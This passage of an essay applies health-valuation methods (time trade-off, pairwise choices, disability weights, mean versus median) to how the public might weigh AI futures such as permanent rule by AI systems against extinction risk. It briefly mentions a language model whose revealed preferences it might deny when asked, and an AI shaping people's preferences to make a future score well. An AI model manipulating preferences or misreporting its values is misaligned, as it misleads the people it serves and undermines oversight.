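Health researchers usually fix the scale by giving the two options different lengths of life. Bansback, Hole and colleagues (2014), in *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states*, surveyed 1,799 UK adults online. Each made 15 choices between two lives, and each life consisted of one, five or ten years in an EQ-5D state, followed by death. The researchers scored a life of *t* years as

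value = β*t* + δ*t*,

where β is the value of a year in full health and δ, normally negative, is the change that the health problems make to each year. They put these values into the Bradley–Terry formula and found the β and δ that best fitted the choices.

To get the weight, they asked the fitted model a time trade-off question. A life of *x* healthy years is as good as *t* years in the state when β*x* = (β + δ)*t*. The weight is *x*/*t*, so

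weight = 1 + δ/β.

In the survey, β was 0.393, and δ for extreme pain with no other problems was −0.197, so the weight is 1 − 0.197/0.393, or about 0.50. Ten years in extreme pain would be worth 10 × 0.393 × 0.50, or about 1.96, the same as five healthy years. The model predicts that 60% of people would choose those ten years over four healthy years, which are worth 1.57.

State 21231, which means slight problems with walking and usual activities and moderate pain, gets a weight of 0.79, close to the 0.81 in the English value set. The worst state gets −0.845 without a separate procedure for states worse than being dead.

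Dividing δ by β also removes the arbitrary unit they share. As respondents tired, their choices became noisier, and the estimate of β fell from 0.431 in the first five choices to 0.384 in the last five. But δ for extreme pain shrank as well, so the weight of extreme pain (δ/β) hardly changed, moving from 0.50 to 0.51.

The drawback is that an error in β affects every weight. Only 18 of the 120 pairs in the survey offered lives of different lengths, so the estimate of β was fairly imprecise. Of the people who saw at least one such pair, 17% never chose the shorter life. Some may have refused to trade time at all, but most saw only a few of these pairs, and the longer life was often the better one.

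### Two versions of zero

Researchers can also fix the scale by offering immediate death as an option and setting its score to 0. In theory this gives the same weights as using duration, because dying immediately is the same as living for zero years. *Immediate Death* (Pullenayegum, Jonker and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using the choices of 970 people in Trinidad and Tobago. The weight of the worst health state varied greatly.

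| Assumption about time | Immediate death set to 0 | Zero years of life set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts the same | 0.34 | −1.03 |
| Later years count less | −0.21 | −0.54 |

A separate time trade-off study in the same country had found −0.61, and the estimate that used duration and allowed for discounting came closest to that. When the researchers assumed that every year counts the same, immediate death scored −2.1 on the duration scale. People avoided the option described as "immediate death" far more than they would have if they thought of it only as a life of no length. Allowing for discounting raised the score to −0.28, still below zero.

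An AI study could use the chance of humanity's survival in place of years. If *s* is that chance, the self-governed future is worth β*s* and the caretaker future β*s* + δ*s*, so the formula for the weight stays the same. With invented values of 20 for β and −2 for δ, the caretaker future has a weight of 0.90. The model then predicts that 73% of people would choose a self-governed future with a 5% risk of extinction over a caretaker future with no risk. At a 10% risk, people would split evenly, and at 15%, 27% would choose the self-governed future.

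The results from Trinidad and Tobago suggest leaving out any option in which extinction is certain. People might avoid such an option so strongly that including it would distort the whole scale, and the researchers don't need it to estimate β.

### How disability weights were tied to death

The largest use of pairwise choices in health is in the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health the world loses to each disease. Its disability weights reverse the scale of health-state weights, with 0 for full health and 1 for death. The study's first large set of weights, in 1996, came from a panel of health experts who mostly answered person trade-off questions. Critics objected to both the method and the choice of panel.

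For the 2010 edition, *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) collected answers from 30,230 members of the public in 167 countries, through surveys in five countries and an open website. Respondents read short descriptions of two people and said which one was healthier. A statistical model much like Bradley–Terry turned the answers into scores.

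Some respondents also answered a question used to set the scores relative to death. They compared two health programmes and said which produced more health overall. One prevented 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills quickly. The other prevented a larger number, from 1,500 to 10,000, from getting an illness that isn't fatal but lasts for life. If respondents are evenly split when the second programme helps 5,000 people, each case of the lifelong illness counts as 1,000/5,000 of a death, which is a disability weight of 0.2.

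*Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) repeated the exercise online in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. The pairwise choices worked well. People who saw the same pair twice gave the same answer about three quarters of the time, and the scores from any two countries correlated at 0.85 or higher.

The question about death worked badly. Someone who gives an illness a disability weight of 0.2 should choose the life-saving programme when the other programme helps 1,500 people, and switch when it helps 10,000. But increasing the number helped from 1,500 to 10,000 raised the share choosing the other programme by an average of only 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents and 19 among the most educated. Haagsma and colleagues suggest that many people were answering at random. The study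 used the 2010 weights to fix the scale instead, so its results contain no new information about how Europeans compare illness with death. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* similarly took its scale from the 2013 global weights.

This result is discouraging for a survey of AI futures, because the acceptable risk of extinction depends on the comparison that failed. In an online survey, people could probably rank ten futures quite reliably but give almost useless answers about how each compares with everyone dying.

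In *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* (2016), Ock, Ahn and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by including "full health" and "being dead" among the states that people compared, so that they could derive the whole scale from pairwise choices. With AI futures, this scale would depend on a handful of unusual answers. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 730 choose the self-governed future over the caretaker future, and 990 choose the caretaker future over extinction. The gaps in score are about 1.0 and 4.6, which gives the caretaker future a weight of 4.6/5.6, or 0.82. If 999 people choose the caretaker future over extinction, the weight rises to 0.87, a difference that nine careless answers could explain.

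Even the ranking may differ between countries more than the correlations suggest. Salomon and colleagues concluded that people across cultures broadly agree about losses of health. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* surveyed 37,318 people and also found a high correlation with the global weights, but 55 of 226 weights differed by more than a factor of two.

The wording of the question also matters. In the European study, profound intellectual disability got a disability weight of 0.21, lower than back pain at about 0.3 or more. The question asked who was healthier, and Haagsma and colleagues suggest that respondents may not think of a disability as an illness. An AI survey should ask people which future they would prefer, because asking which is "more advanced" or "safer" could produce a different ranking.

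### When the order is not enough

Whitfill and Slocum give a short proof that order alone can't identify the best model. In their example, two models differ on two prompts, and each gives the better response to one of them. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt, so their pairwise choices are identical, but they prefer different models because they disagree about which prompt matters more. Any training method that uses only those choices must pick the same model for both developers, which will be the wrong model for one of them.

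The same can happen with AI futures. In an invented example, everyone in population A gives the caretaker future a weight of 0.60, everyone in population B gives it 0.95, and nobody makes mistakes.

| Choice | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-governed or caretaker future | Self-governed | Self-governed |
| Caretaker future or extinction | Caretaker | Caretaker |
| Self-governed future or extinction | Self-governed | Self-governed |
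| Caretaker future for certain, or an 88% chance of the self-governed future and a 12% chance of extinction | Gamble | Caretaker |

The populations are the same in the top three rows, but they should get different policies. Of the two policies from earlier, the fast one has a 5% risk of extinction and the cautious one has a 1% risk. The fast policy scores higher for population A (0.85 to 0.75), while the cautious policy scores higher for population B (0.96 to 0.94).

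The last row is also a pairwise choice, yet it separates the populations, so the pairwise format doesn't itself lose the information. Whitfill and Slocum's proof covers choices between two responses to the same prompt, which never require people to weigh one prompt against another. Adding a risk or a number of years to the choice does make people weigh outcomes against each other. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying choices between lotteries in future work.

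Their experiments give some idea of how often strength of preference matters. In one, evaluators chose between two models' responses to each of three prompts, said how much they would pay for each better response, and then said which model they preferred overall. A method that used the amounts picked the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and a method that used only the choices did so in 83%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, about one in eight. In those cases, the method that used the amounts picked the preferred model 92% of the time, and the one that used only the choices did so 33% of the time.

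The benefit was less clear when the researchers trained full-size models on their payment data. The model trained on amounts favoured the preferred response 51.6% of the time, against 51.1% for the model trained on choices. When the researchers gave more weight to responses that evaluators would pay more for, the scores were 56.7% and 52.8%. The model trained on amounts did worse on differences of style, at 55.6% against 66.7%, as one would expect if it had learned to concentrate on the more important differences, though all these scores are low, since guessing would score 50%.

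### Learning what people want from a transplant system

The closest working example of learning how the public values different outcomes comes from heart transplants. Earlier studies of organ allocation often asked people which of two patients should get an organ. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) instead asked what the whole system should achieve, then used a computer to work out which patients should get hearts.

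Respondents compared two sets of results for the US. In one comparison, option B gained 10.4 years of life per donor heart, against 9.7 for option A. It also had fewer deaths on the waiting list, but gave fewer transplants to patients from poor areas. The other results were the share of patients who get a transplant within a year, the same share among patients who are hard to match biologically, and the distance each heart travels. People could also choose "too close to call".

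An algorithm tracked every set of weights on the six results that fitted the answers so far, and chose each new pair to rule out many of those sets. The 26 people who finished needed an average of 39.8 comparisons (range 17 to 74). Their answers implied average weights of 37% for years of life gained, 28% for survival on the waiting list and 4% for distance.

These choices reveal strength of preference because the outcomes are given as amounts. If someone gives up 55 transplants for patients from poor areas to prevent 692 deaths, their choice gives some information about the rate at which they would trade one for the other, as it does when people trade years of life for better health.

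The researchers averaged the weights, trained a policy to score well under them, and tested it on records from April to December 2019. The new policy achieved 95% of the best possible score, compared with 66% for current US policy. Achieving the best possible score would require knowing in advance which patients and hearts would arrive. The new policy raised the years of life gained per donor from 4.5 to 10.1, but it also increased the average distance hearts travelled from 610 to 731 miles.

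But most of this improvement didn't depend on asking people. A rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years achieved 92%. Knowing people's other values added only three percentage points, partly because years of life had the largest weight. The respondents came from academic communities, and the study left out those who gave up partway. The fitted weights correctly predicted 76% of each person's answers to ten further questions, or 80% excluding the "too close to call" answers.

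AI futures would be harder to compare this way. The six transplant results are numbers, and the model assumes that each extra unit of one result is worth the same whatever the others are. Control over AI systems doesn't come in such units, and losing it may matter more when people have also lost their jobs. The transplant study also only compared ways of running the same system, so it didn't need a scale from death to full health.

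### Asking language models instead of people

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from "You receive a pet parrot" to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel out any preference for one position. They then fitted Thurstone's model to the answers, allowing a different amount of random variation for each outcome.

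Larger models gave more consistent answers. The largest preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the sets of three options that the researchers checked. Larger models' scores for gambles were also closer to the average of the scores for the possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

The researchers then varied quantities, much as health researchers vary years. They asked about *N* lives in different countries and fitted the curve

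score = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

for each country. Two numbers of lives with the same score are an even exchange. By this measure, GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States, although the same model might deny any such preference when asked directly.

Some of these outcomes closely resemble AI futures, and a language model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. But the answers are evidence about the models rather than the public, since no member of the public took part. They depend on the models' training text and on how developers adjusted the models afterwards. Even the study's "citizen assembly", which the researchers used as a target for changing one model's values, was a simulation based on profiles from US census data.

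A model might still predict what people would say, but researchers would have to check its predictions against real answers. The transplant study made this check for 13 respondents who had explained their choices in writing. Language models that saw a person's earlier answers and explanations predicted at most 79% of that person's further choices, compared with 82% for the simple weighted sum. A model would have even less evidence to use when predicting choices about futures nobody has lived through.

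### Choices online and gambles in person

A pairwise choice is easy to answer but gives little information about any one person. Someone who refuses a 10% risk of extinction shows only that their weight for the caretaker future is above 0.90, while ten standard gamble questions can narrow it to within a percentage point. Researchers can compensate by surveying more people, but Bansback and colleagues got more stable results by giving each person 10 or 15 choices than by giving a larger group five each.

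The number of futures has to stay small, though, because ten futures make 45 pairs and 50 make 1,225. Wiedermann and Frick advise describing each option with about seven attributes, and nine at most. The caretaker future has eight attributes, but respondents can skim the ones that are the same in both options if the survey highlights the differences.

Pairwise choices are easy to answer, which also makes it harder to notice when people aren't paying attention. Bansback and colleagues excluded 17% of those who started the choices because they finished the whole survey in under three minutes. Random answers pull the share choosing each option towards 50%, which looks the same as a weak preference. An interviewer can ask someone why they accepted a risk that everyone would die, but it is difficult to tell from clicks alone whether people chose carefully or found the choice hard.

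If a government only has to choose between AI futures with the same risk of extinction, online choices are probably enough, as long as some of those choices involve amounts or gambles between the futures. If the risks differ, a study should use online choices to compare the futures with each other, and interview a few hundred people about how each future compares with extinction. Some of the online choices should include the same risks as the interviews. If 30% of people accept a 1% risk of extinction in the interviews and 60% do online, the government shouldn't use the online answers to decide how much risk to take.

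## Asking people to value a life they have not lived

Nobody who values the caretaker future in a survey will have lived in it. Most people who value health states haven't lived in them either, but health researchers can compare their answers with those of patients who have.

### Patients and the public

Patients usually give their own condition a higher weight than the public does. *Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) combined 30 studies that compared patients with other people, mostly members of the public. Patients' weights were 0.05 higher on average with the time trade-off and about the same with the standard gamble. But in most of these studies the patients valued a written description, as everyone else did. The time trade-off gap was only 0.02 when both groups valued a description and 0.24 when patients valued their own health, though the larger figure comes from just three comparisons.

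An earlier analysis, *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences* (Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues, 2006), found no overall gap. Peeters notes that it covered only 11 studies and may have counted some groups of people more than once. The two analyses still agree on the main point. According to *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values*, the earlier one also found higher weights when patients valued their own health.

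Some studies find a gap between patients and the public even when both read the same text. Carlisle, Kowalski and colleagues (2025), in *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer*, asked 70 members of the US public and 72 thyroid cancer survivors to value ten descriptions of the disease and its treatment. The public's weights were 0.044 lower, which means they would give up about five more months out of ten years of life. But Carlisle and colleagues also cite a study in which people with breast or bowel cancer gave lower weights than the public, especially to poor states of health.

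Patients and the public can also disagree about which problems matter most. *To What Extent Do Patient Preferences Differ From General Population Preferences?* found that 1,700 German and Spanish patients with rheumatism or diabetes cared more than the public about mobility, self-care or usual activities. *Investigating the importance of EQ-5D domains and two bolt-on items* (2025) found nearly the opposite pattern in people with leukaemia, who cared less about mobility and self-care and relatively more about pain and anxiety. Because the differences vary between patient groups, no single correction could turn the public's weights into patients' weights.

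Sweden has both experience-based and hypothetical value sets for the five-level EQ-5D. Burström, Teni and colleagues (2020), in *Experience-Based Swedish TTO and VAS Value Sets for EQ-5D-5L Health States*, used people's values for their own current health. Sun, Chuang and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden*, interviewed people about states they had to imagine. The worst state has a weight of 0.244 in the experience-based set and −0.314 in the hypothetical set. For mild states, the experience-based weights are lower, and even having no problems on any dimension has a weight of only 0.976.

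Experience may explain only part of this difference, because the two studies asked different questions. Changing the question alone raised the average weight that the Chinese diabetes patients gave their own health from 0.70 to 0.87. Sweden's earlier experience-based value set used the question that produced the higher figure, according to *Influence of elicitation procedure and phrasing on health state valuations*. In *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011) suspect that most of the gap between patients and the public comes from measurement. Very ill people also rarely answer surveys, and only one of the 784 people in Sun and colleagues' study was unable to walk about.

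### Why the answers differ

The most popular explanation is that patients adapt and healthy people don't expect them to. Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues reviewed 82 papers on the subject in *Whom should we ask?* (2020) and found several kinds of adaptation. A paralysed cyclist may take up a wheelchair sport, get better at using their remaining abilities, or come to want different things. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues prompted 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people to report their mood at random moments for a week. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy group's, but healthy people had expected dialysis to make moods much worse.

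Adaptation is often incomplete. The 29 paralysed accident victims in a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues were clearly less happy than the comparison group, scoring 2.96 against 3.82 on a scale from 0 to 5, although the study is famous for showing how well people adjust.

Another explanation is that people imagine the change rather than the life that follows. Helgesson and colleagues quote the economist Paul Dolan, who argued in 2008 that people asked about an illness think mostly of its worst effects and the ones they would feel first. They also overlook what the illness leaves unchanged. David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman showed the same thing outside health in 1998. Students in California and the Midwest were about equally satisfied with their lives, yet both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied, apparently because the question made them think about the weather.

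Patients and healthy people also judge from different reference points. A healthy person may think paralysis on one side is almost as bad as the same paralysis with loss of speech, while to a patient the difference is enormous. But someone who has been ill for years may no longer remember what full health is like, which makes the top of the scale hard to judge.

Finally, a description leaves out details. A patient who reads "moderate pain" can fill them in by remembering how they managed it at work, while a healthy reader has to invent them.

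These explanations have different implications for an analyst. If the public's weights are low because the description is thin, a better description should raise them. If patients' weights are high because they have learned new skills, their lives really have improved. But if patients have lowered their expectations or can't admit how ill they are, many people would hesitate to count the higher weight as good news.

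### Whose weights a health service should use

The main argument for using the public's weights is that the public pays. A tax-funded health service works like insurance, which people buy before they know which illnesses they will get. Supporters conclude that people's preferences at that point should decide what the service covers. In England, NICE requires valuation studies to reflect the general population.

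Helgesson and colleagues object that this confuses two questions. Taxpayers can decide how much to spend on treating blindness and still ask blind people how bad it is. The public's weights also aren't a judgment about what society should do. The interviews ask people to think about their own health from a personal point of view, as OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* explains. The insurance argument can even support asking patients, because people who don't know which illness they will get have good reason to find out what each one is like.

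Another argument for using the public's weights is that patients have a stake in the result. But patients who wanted funding for a cure would have reason to exaggerate how bad their illness is, and they usually give it higher weights than the public does. Those higher weights weaken the case for a cure and strengthen the case for treatments that extend life with the illness. In an invented example, the public gives an illness a weight of 0.6 and patients give it 0.8. Curing someone for ten years gains 4 QALYs with the public's weight and 2 with the patients'. Keeping someone with the illness alive for ten more years gains 6 QALYs with the public's weight and 8 with the patients'.

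Helgesson and colleagues conclude that patients are probably the more accurate source because they know more about the condition, though they can deceive themselves about it. This seems right about accuracy, but it leaves open who should have the final say.

Most countries that use EQ-5D rely on values from people who imagine being in each health state. Sweden is the main exception, although Germany also has an experience-based value set, built from ratings, according to *Predictive ability of the American Society of Anaesthesiologists physical status classification system*. TLV, the agency that decides which medicines Sweden subsidises, used to say it preferred weights from people with the condition to averages from the public. Under TLV's *Allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2026), in force since October, weights must still start from patients' reports of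 how they experience their health. But a company may use patients' answers to a questionnaire such as EQ-5D if it names the value set, which seems to leave room for the public's weights. Sun and colleagues advise Swedish analysts to calculate results with both sets for now.

### What people choose and what they experience

Dolan and Kahneman argued in 2008 that the dispute is partly about what a weight should measure. Decision utility is how much people want an outcome, as shown by their choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels while they live through it. The standard gamble and the time trade-off measure decision utility, even when patients answer, because they still have to choose between their present life and an imagined one in full health. Dolan and Kahneman think we can learn little about experience from such choices, and that economists should measure feelings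 more directly.

The distinction between life satisfaction and moment-to-moment feelings matters for AI futures because the two measures can give different results about work. Andreas Knabe and colleagues reported in 2010 that unemployed Germans were much less satisfied with their lives than employed ones. But when both groups described the previous day hour by hour, their average feelings were about the same. The unemployed felt worse during similar activities, but they did more enjoyable things while the employed were at work. An analyst who measured only moment-to-moment feelings would conclude that losing a job does little harm, but the people who had lost their jobs would disagree.

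Asking people who remember a condition doesn't settle such disagreements either. In 2006, Dylan Smith and colleagues compared people living with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen that diverts waste into a bag, with people whose colostomy had been reversed. The former patients valued life with a colostomy less than the current patients did. They may have forgotten how well they had coped, or the current patients may have talked themselves into contentment.

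The strongest objection to relying on experience is an old example that Helgesson and colleagues take from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff and others. A slave may be happy and even prefer slavery, but slavery still harms the slave's interests. By the same reasoning, someone could accept that people in the caretaker future would be perfectly content and still give that future a low weight, because those people can't overrule the systems that govern them.

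### Experiences that change the person

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices pose a deeper problem than poor prediction. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, such as what it is like to see colour. Some also change what a person cares about most. Paul calls an experience that does both "transformative", and her main real-life example is having a first child.

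Paul's best-known thought experiment is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted, and they say they love it and that no human could understand what it is like. Paul argues that the ordinary way to choose rationally is to imagine each outcome, judge how good it would be for you and compare them. You can't do this for life as a vampire, because you don't know what it is like. Even if you could, you would have to decide whether to go by your present preferences, when drinking blood disgusts you, or the ones you would have afterwards, when you would enjoy it. Your friends' reports don't settle the matter, because becoming vampires changed what they like as well as what they know.

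Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally if they ask something else, namely whether they want to discover who they would become.

One reply is that you can know how good something is without knowing what it is like. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats the problem as ordinary uncertainty about one's own utilities. Suppose you think there is a 70% chance that you would adapt to the caretaker future and give it a weight of 0.95, and a 30% chance that you would hate it and give it 0.40. Your expected weight is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.785. You can estimate the probabilities from other people's experiences, adjusting for how similar those people are to you.

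Paul answers that someone who chooses a life by consulting statistics about other people gives up their own point of view. This is a serious worry for someone deciding whether to have a child. It matters less for a government, which always has to rely on statistics about people's lives, but the government does need to have those statistics.

In a different reply, Elizabeth Barnes argues that a woman who doesn't want children can reasonably refuse motherhood even if she knows it would change her preferences and she would then be glad of it, because she doesn't want to become that person. On this view, people can judge a transformation by their present values without knowing what life afterwards would be like. Many people would presumably do this if offered a pill that made them enjoy obedience.

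In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that a person should resolve conflicts between present and later preferences by averaging the utilities of their past, present and future selves, each with its own weight. Someone deciding whether to have a child would count both their present love of quiet weekends and the love they would later have for the child. The proposal requires a common scale for the different selves' utilities, and people must still decide how much each self counts. People who agree with Barnes will give a future self very little weight if they disapprove of how it came about.

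### What changes with an AI future

For an illness, researchers can check whether the public's weights are too low by asking patients. They have no such check for the caretaker future, and they can't assume that the error found in health applies to it. Suppose a survey gives the caretaker future a weight of 0.70, with extinction at 0. The true weight would be 0.94 if respondents underestimated it by 0.24, as people may do with illness, and 0.46 if they overestimated it by the same amount. A weight of 0.94 would be enough to put the cautious policy ahead of the fast one.

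Even the direction of the error is hard to guess. The only real difference between the caretaker future and the self-governed one is the power to change course, so people comparing the two may give that power too much attention, as the students did with California's weather, and the caretaker future's weight could come out too low. If they compare the caretaker future with today's world, they may focus on secure income and free time instead, which could make the weight too high.

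Life in the future may also change what people want, as life under past political systems has. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found in 2007 that, years after reunification, East Germans still wanted the state to do more than West Germans did, and estimated that the difference would take one or two generations to disappear. A population raised in the caretaker future might find elections strange and risky.

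Pettigrew's averaging shows how much could depend on this. If people today give the caretaker future 0.60 and the people they would become give it 0.95, the average is

weight = *a* × 0.60 + (1 − *a*) × 0.95,

where *a* is the importance of the present self. The cautious policy leads only if the result is above 0.88, which requires *a* to be below 0.2. A government that wanted to approve the caretaker future could get there by counting future contentment heavily enough. Worse, an AI system that could shape people's preferences could raise the score of any future by making its inhabitants like it. This is a good reason to give little weight to preferences that the future itself would produce, at least where people today would object to the way it produced them.

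A survey can find out whether respondents object to the caretaker future itself or only expect to be unhappy in it. After respondents give their first weight, the interviewer could tell them that ten years on, nearly everyone in that future is content and few people miss elections. A respondent who then raises the weight from 0.70 to 0.90 was mostly predicting unhappiness. One who stays at 0.70 objects to the arrangement, and one who lowers the weight may find the contentment sinister.

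Illness usually affects one person at a time, but AI could change everyone's life at once. A shared change could be easier to adapt to. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues found in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, even though little about their daily lives changed. A plausible reason is that nobody expects retired people to work. If nobody worked, the shame of being unemployed might disappear. But an ill person can depend on healthy people and on institutions that still function, while a whole society that had made a mistake would have nobody outside it to help.

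The caretaker future is also permanent, which lowers its value to anyone who is unsure what it would be like. Suppose a respondent gives today's world a weight of 0.80 and thinks the caretaker future is equally likely to be worth 0.95 or 0.45. If there is no way back, its expected weight is 0.70. If people could try it briefly before deciding whether to stay, they would stay in the good case and leave in the bad one, so the expected weight would be 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.875. Being able to leave therefore adds 0.175. This calculation assumes that people in the bad case would still recognise it as bad, which is less certain if the future also changes what they want.

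### Partial substitutes for having been there

People who have stopped working can describe how life without a job feels after the first few months. Retired people are a better comparison for the caretaker future than unemployed people, because retirees have some income and no duty to look for work. But many of them chose when to stop, and most can look back on a working life, which a child born into the caretaker future could not do.

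Lottery winners show what happens when money stops being a problem. In a tiny study, Brickman and colleagues found that 22 winners were not significantly happier than their comparison group. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a prize. Large prizes raised life satisfaction, and the effect did not fade, although the effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller. These results suggest that secure wealth has lasting value. However, winners are rich compared with their neighbours, and nobody would be if every household had the same wealth. Winners can also keep their jobs, which may not be possible in an AI future.

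Neither group has lost the vote. Foreign residents of the Gulf states often live comfortably under governments they can't remove, and researchers could learn something from them about whether people miss elections in daily life. But most of them chose to move there and can go home, so they can't tell researchers what it is like to be unable to leave.

A simulation could let people live for a few weeks under an AI system whose rules they can't overrule, perhaps in an online community with real money at stake. They would learn how the decisions feel and what annoys them. But studies of disability simulations suggest caution. Arielle Silverman and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who had just done everyday tasks blindfolded judged blind people to be less capable of working and living independently. They had experienced only the first confusing minutes of blindness, the part the public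 already overestimates. A short simulation of the caretaker future could mislead in the same way, or in the opposite way if the first weeks felt like a holiday.

Longer deliberation gives respondents time to think past the moment of change. In 2005 Laura Damschroder and colleagues asked members of the public to think about how people adapt to difficult events, and found that they then gave life with paraplegia a higher value. An AI study could similarly ask people to describe an ordinary day twenty years into the caretaker future, and then discuss it with others. This exercise can help people consider adaptation they had overlooked, but it can also signal which answer the researchers want, so half the groups should think about ways that people fail to adapt. Deliberation also can't supply facts that nobody has, so if opinions still differ after two days of discussion, the reason may be different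 values or different guesses about an unknown life.

Researchers could also test how well people predict their feelings about smaller changes caused by AI. *An experience- and preference-based EQ-5D-3L value set* used data collected over 18 months from people with fractures. An AI study could ask workers whose employer is about to automate their jobs to predict how satisfied they will be in 18 months, then compare their predictions with how satisfied they say they are at that point. If most people were far too pessimistic, a survey about a future with less work could at least report how much its weights would rise if corrected by the same amount. The evidence for this correction would be weakest for features that the workers had not experienced, such as losing the vote.

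### Futures near to and far from present life

How much these substitutes help depends on the future in question.

| Future | Who has lived something similar | What respondents still have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| A shorter working week on the same pay | Part-time workers, people in trials of a four-day week | Whether the benefits last |
| Several years of mass unemployment with a secure income | Unemployed and retired people | What it is like when most people are out of work |
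| The caretaker future | Retired people, residents of rich countries without elections | Permanent rule by AI systems |
| Lives of a thousand years, or human minds merged with AI systems | Nobody | Nearly everything |

A time trade-off about the shorter week would be much like one about a health state. Researchers could ask people who already work such hours the same question, see how much the public's answers differ, and improve the description until the gap narrows. Familiarity seems to narrow the gap in health. In *A Systematic Literature Review of Health Utility Values in Breast Cancer*, patients and the public differed much less about treatments than about stages of the disease, possibly because of what the public had seen or experienced.

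The valuations of unemployed and retired people are two imperfect checks on how the public values mass unemployment. If both groups gave it a much higher weight than the public did, the public would probably be too pessimistic. If the two groups disagreed, the difference would show how much the valuation depends on income and on what society expects.

The caretaker future can only partly be split up in the same way. Evidence from retired people can improve the description of life without work, but the weight will still depend mostly on the respondent's view of being ruled permanently by AI systems. That view is worth measuring because a government needs the agreement of people living now before it takes an irreversible step. The resulting number should be labelled something like "what people today would accept", since it would be a poor forecast of how happy anyone would be.

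Respondents have almost no basis for valuing a merged mind or a life of a thousand years. An interviewer could still get an indifference point from them, and the answers might even be consistent, but the difference between one person's 0.9 and another's 0.2 could reflect only how they feel about the unknown. It would be better to ask questions people can answer from what they know, such as whether they would want such a change to be reversible, how many volunteers should try it first, and how long everyone else should wait before deciding.

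## Combining individual answers into one public scale

A survey of 1,000 people produces 1,000 weights for the caretaker future, but a government comparing policies needs one. Health economists usually take the mean. Using the mean can determine which policy ranks first, and it relies on a comparison between people that interviewers cannot check.

### From interviews to a value set

For the new UK value set, researchers had to turn roughly 12,000 answers about 102 health states into weights for all 3,125 EQ-5D states.

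They began by removing some answers. Rowen and colleagues had set the rules in advance, and these covered answers that respondents themselves had marked as wrong and interviewers who didn't follow the procedure. A regression then estimated how much each health problem lowers the weight. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* used a random-effects Tobit model, which in simplified form assumes

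value = 1 − losses for the state's problems + respondent's own shift + random error.

The shift, which averages zero across respondents, allows for people who give low or high values to everything. Because the interview can't record values below −1, the Tobit part of the model treats an answer of −1 as "−1 or lower" and estimates how far below −1 people would have gone. The published weight is in effect an estimated mean.

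Devlin, Shah and Buckingham (2017), in *What is the Normative Basis for Selecting the Measure of 'Average' Preferences*, compare combining people's answers to an election. Discarding an unusable answer is like rejecting a spoiled ballot. In an earlier study, some people rated "dead" at both 0 and 100, once for hell and once for heaven. But excluding a sincere answer that only looks irrational is like taking away someone's vote. Schneider (2021), in *Social tariffs and democratic choice*, criticizes the 1990s UK study for dropping 399 people (12%) because of missing values, since people who leave gaps are unlikely to be a random sample. *Preference Aggregation in the Health Utilities Index Mark 2 and 3* warns that excluding people for "illogical" answers weakens the justification for using the average at all.

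### Mean or median

People's answers are often so spread out that there is no obvious middle. When 443 people in the UK valued one fairly severe state, the mean was 0.38, the median was 0.50 and the most common answer was 1. In Schneider's example, 735 people valued a state with extreme pain and no other problems. The median was 0.43, but a minority with very negative answers pulled the mean down to 0.24, and 58% would have preferred a higher value than the mean.

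Five invented respondents show how this could change a decision about AI. As before, the scores are based on a 5% risk of extinction under the fast policy and 1% under the cautious one.

| Respondent | Weight of caretaker future | Score of fast policy | Score of cautious policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 | Cautious |
| B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.97 | Cautious |
| C | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 | Cautious |
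| D | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | Cautious |
| E | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.64 | Fast |
| Mean | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.90 | Fast |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 | Cautious |

The mean favours the fast policy because E gains 0.16 from it, while the other four lose about 0.10 between them. Unlike the median, the mean can be multiplied by the number of people to give the total benefit. But using the mean also gives a few people a great deal of influence. Devlin and colleagues cite a 1985 British survey on safety in which the value of a statistical life was £1.43 million by the mean and £500,000 by the median. The researchers who ran it worried that using the mean would let a minority with strong views drag along "an unwilling majority".

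Using the mean also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose E's true weight is 0.80. E would still prefer the fast policy, but an honest answer would raise the mean to 0.92 and the cautious policy would win. E can get the fast policy by answering 0.40 instead. This exaggeration would not change the median, which is 0.95 with either answer.

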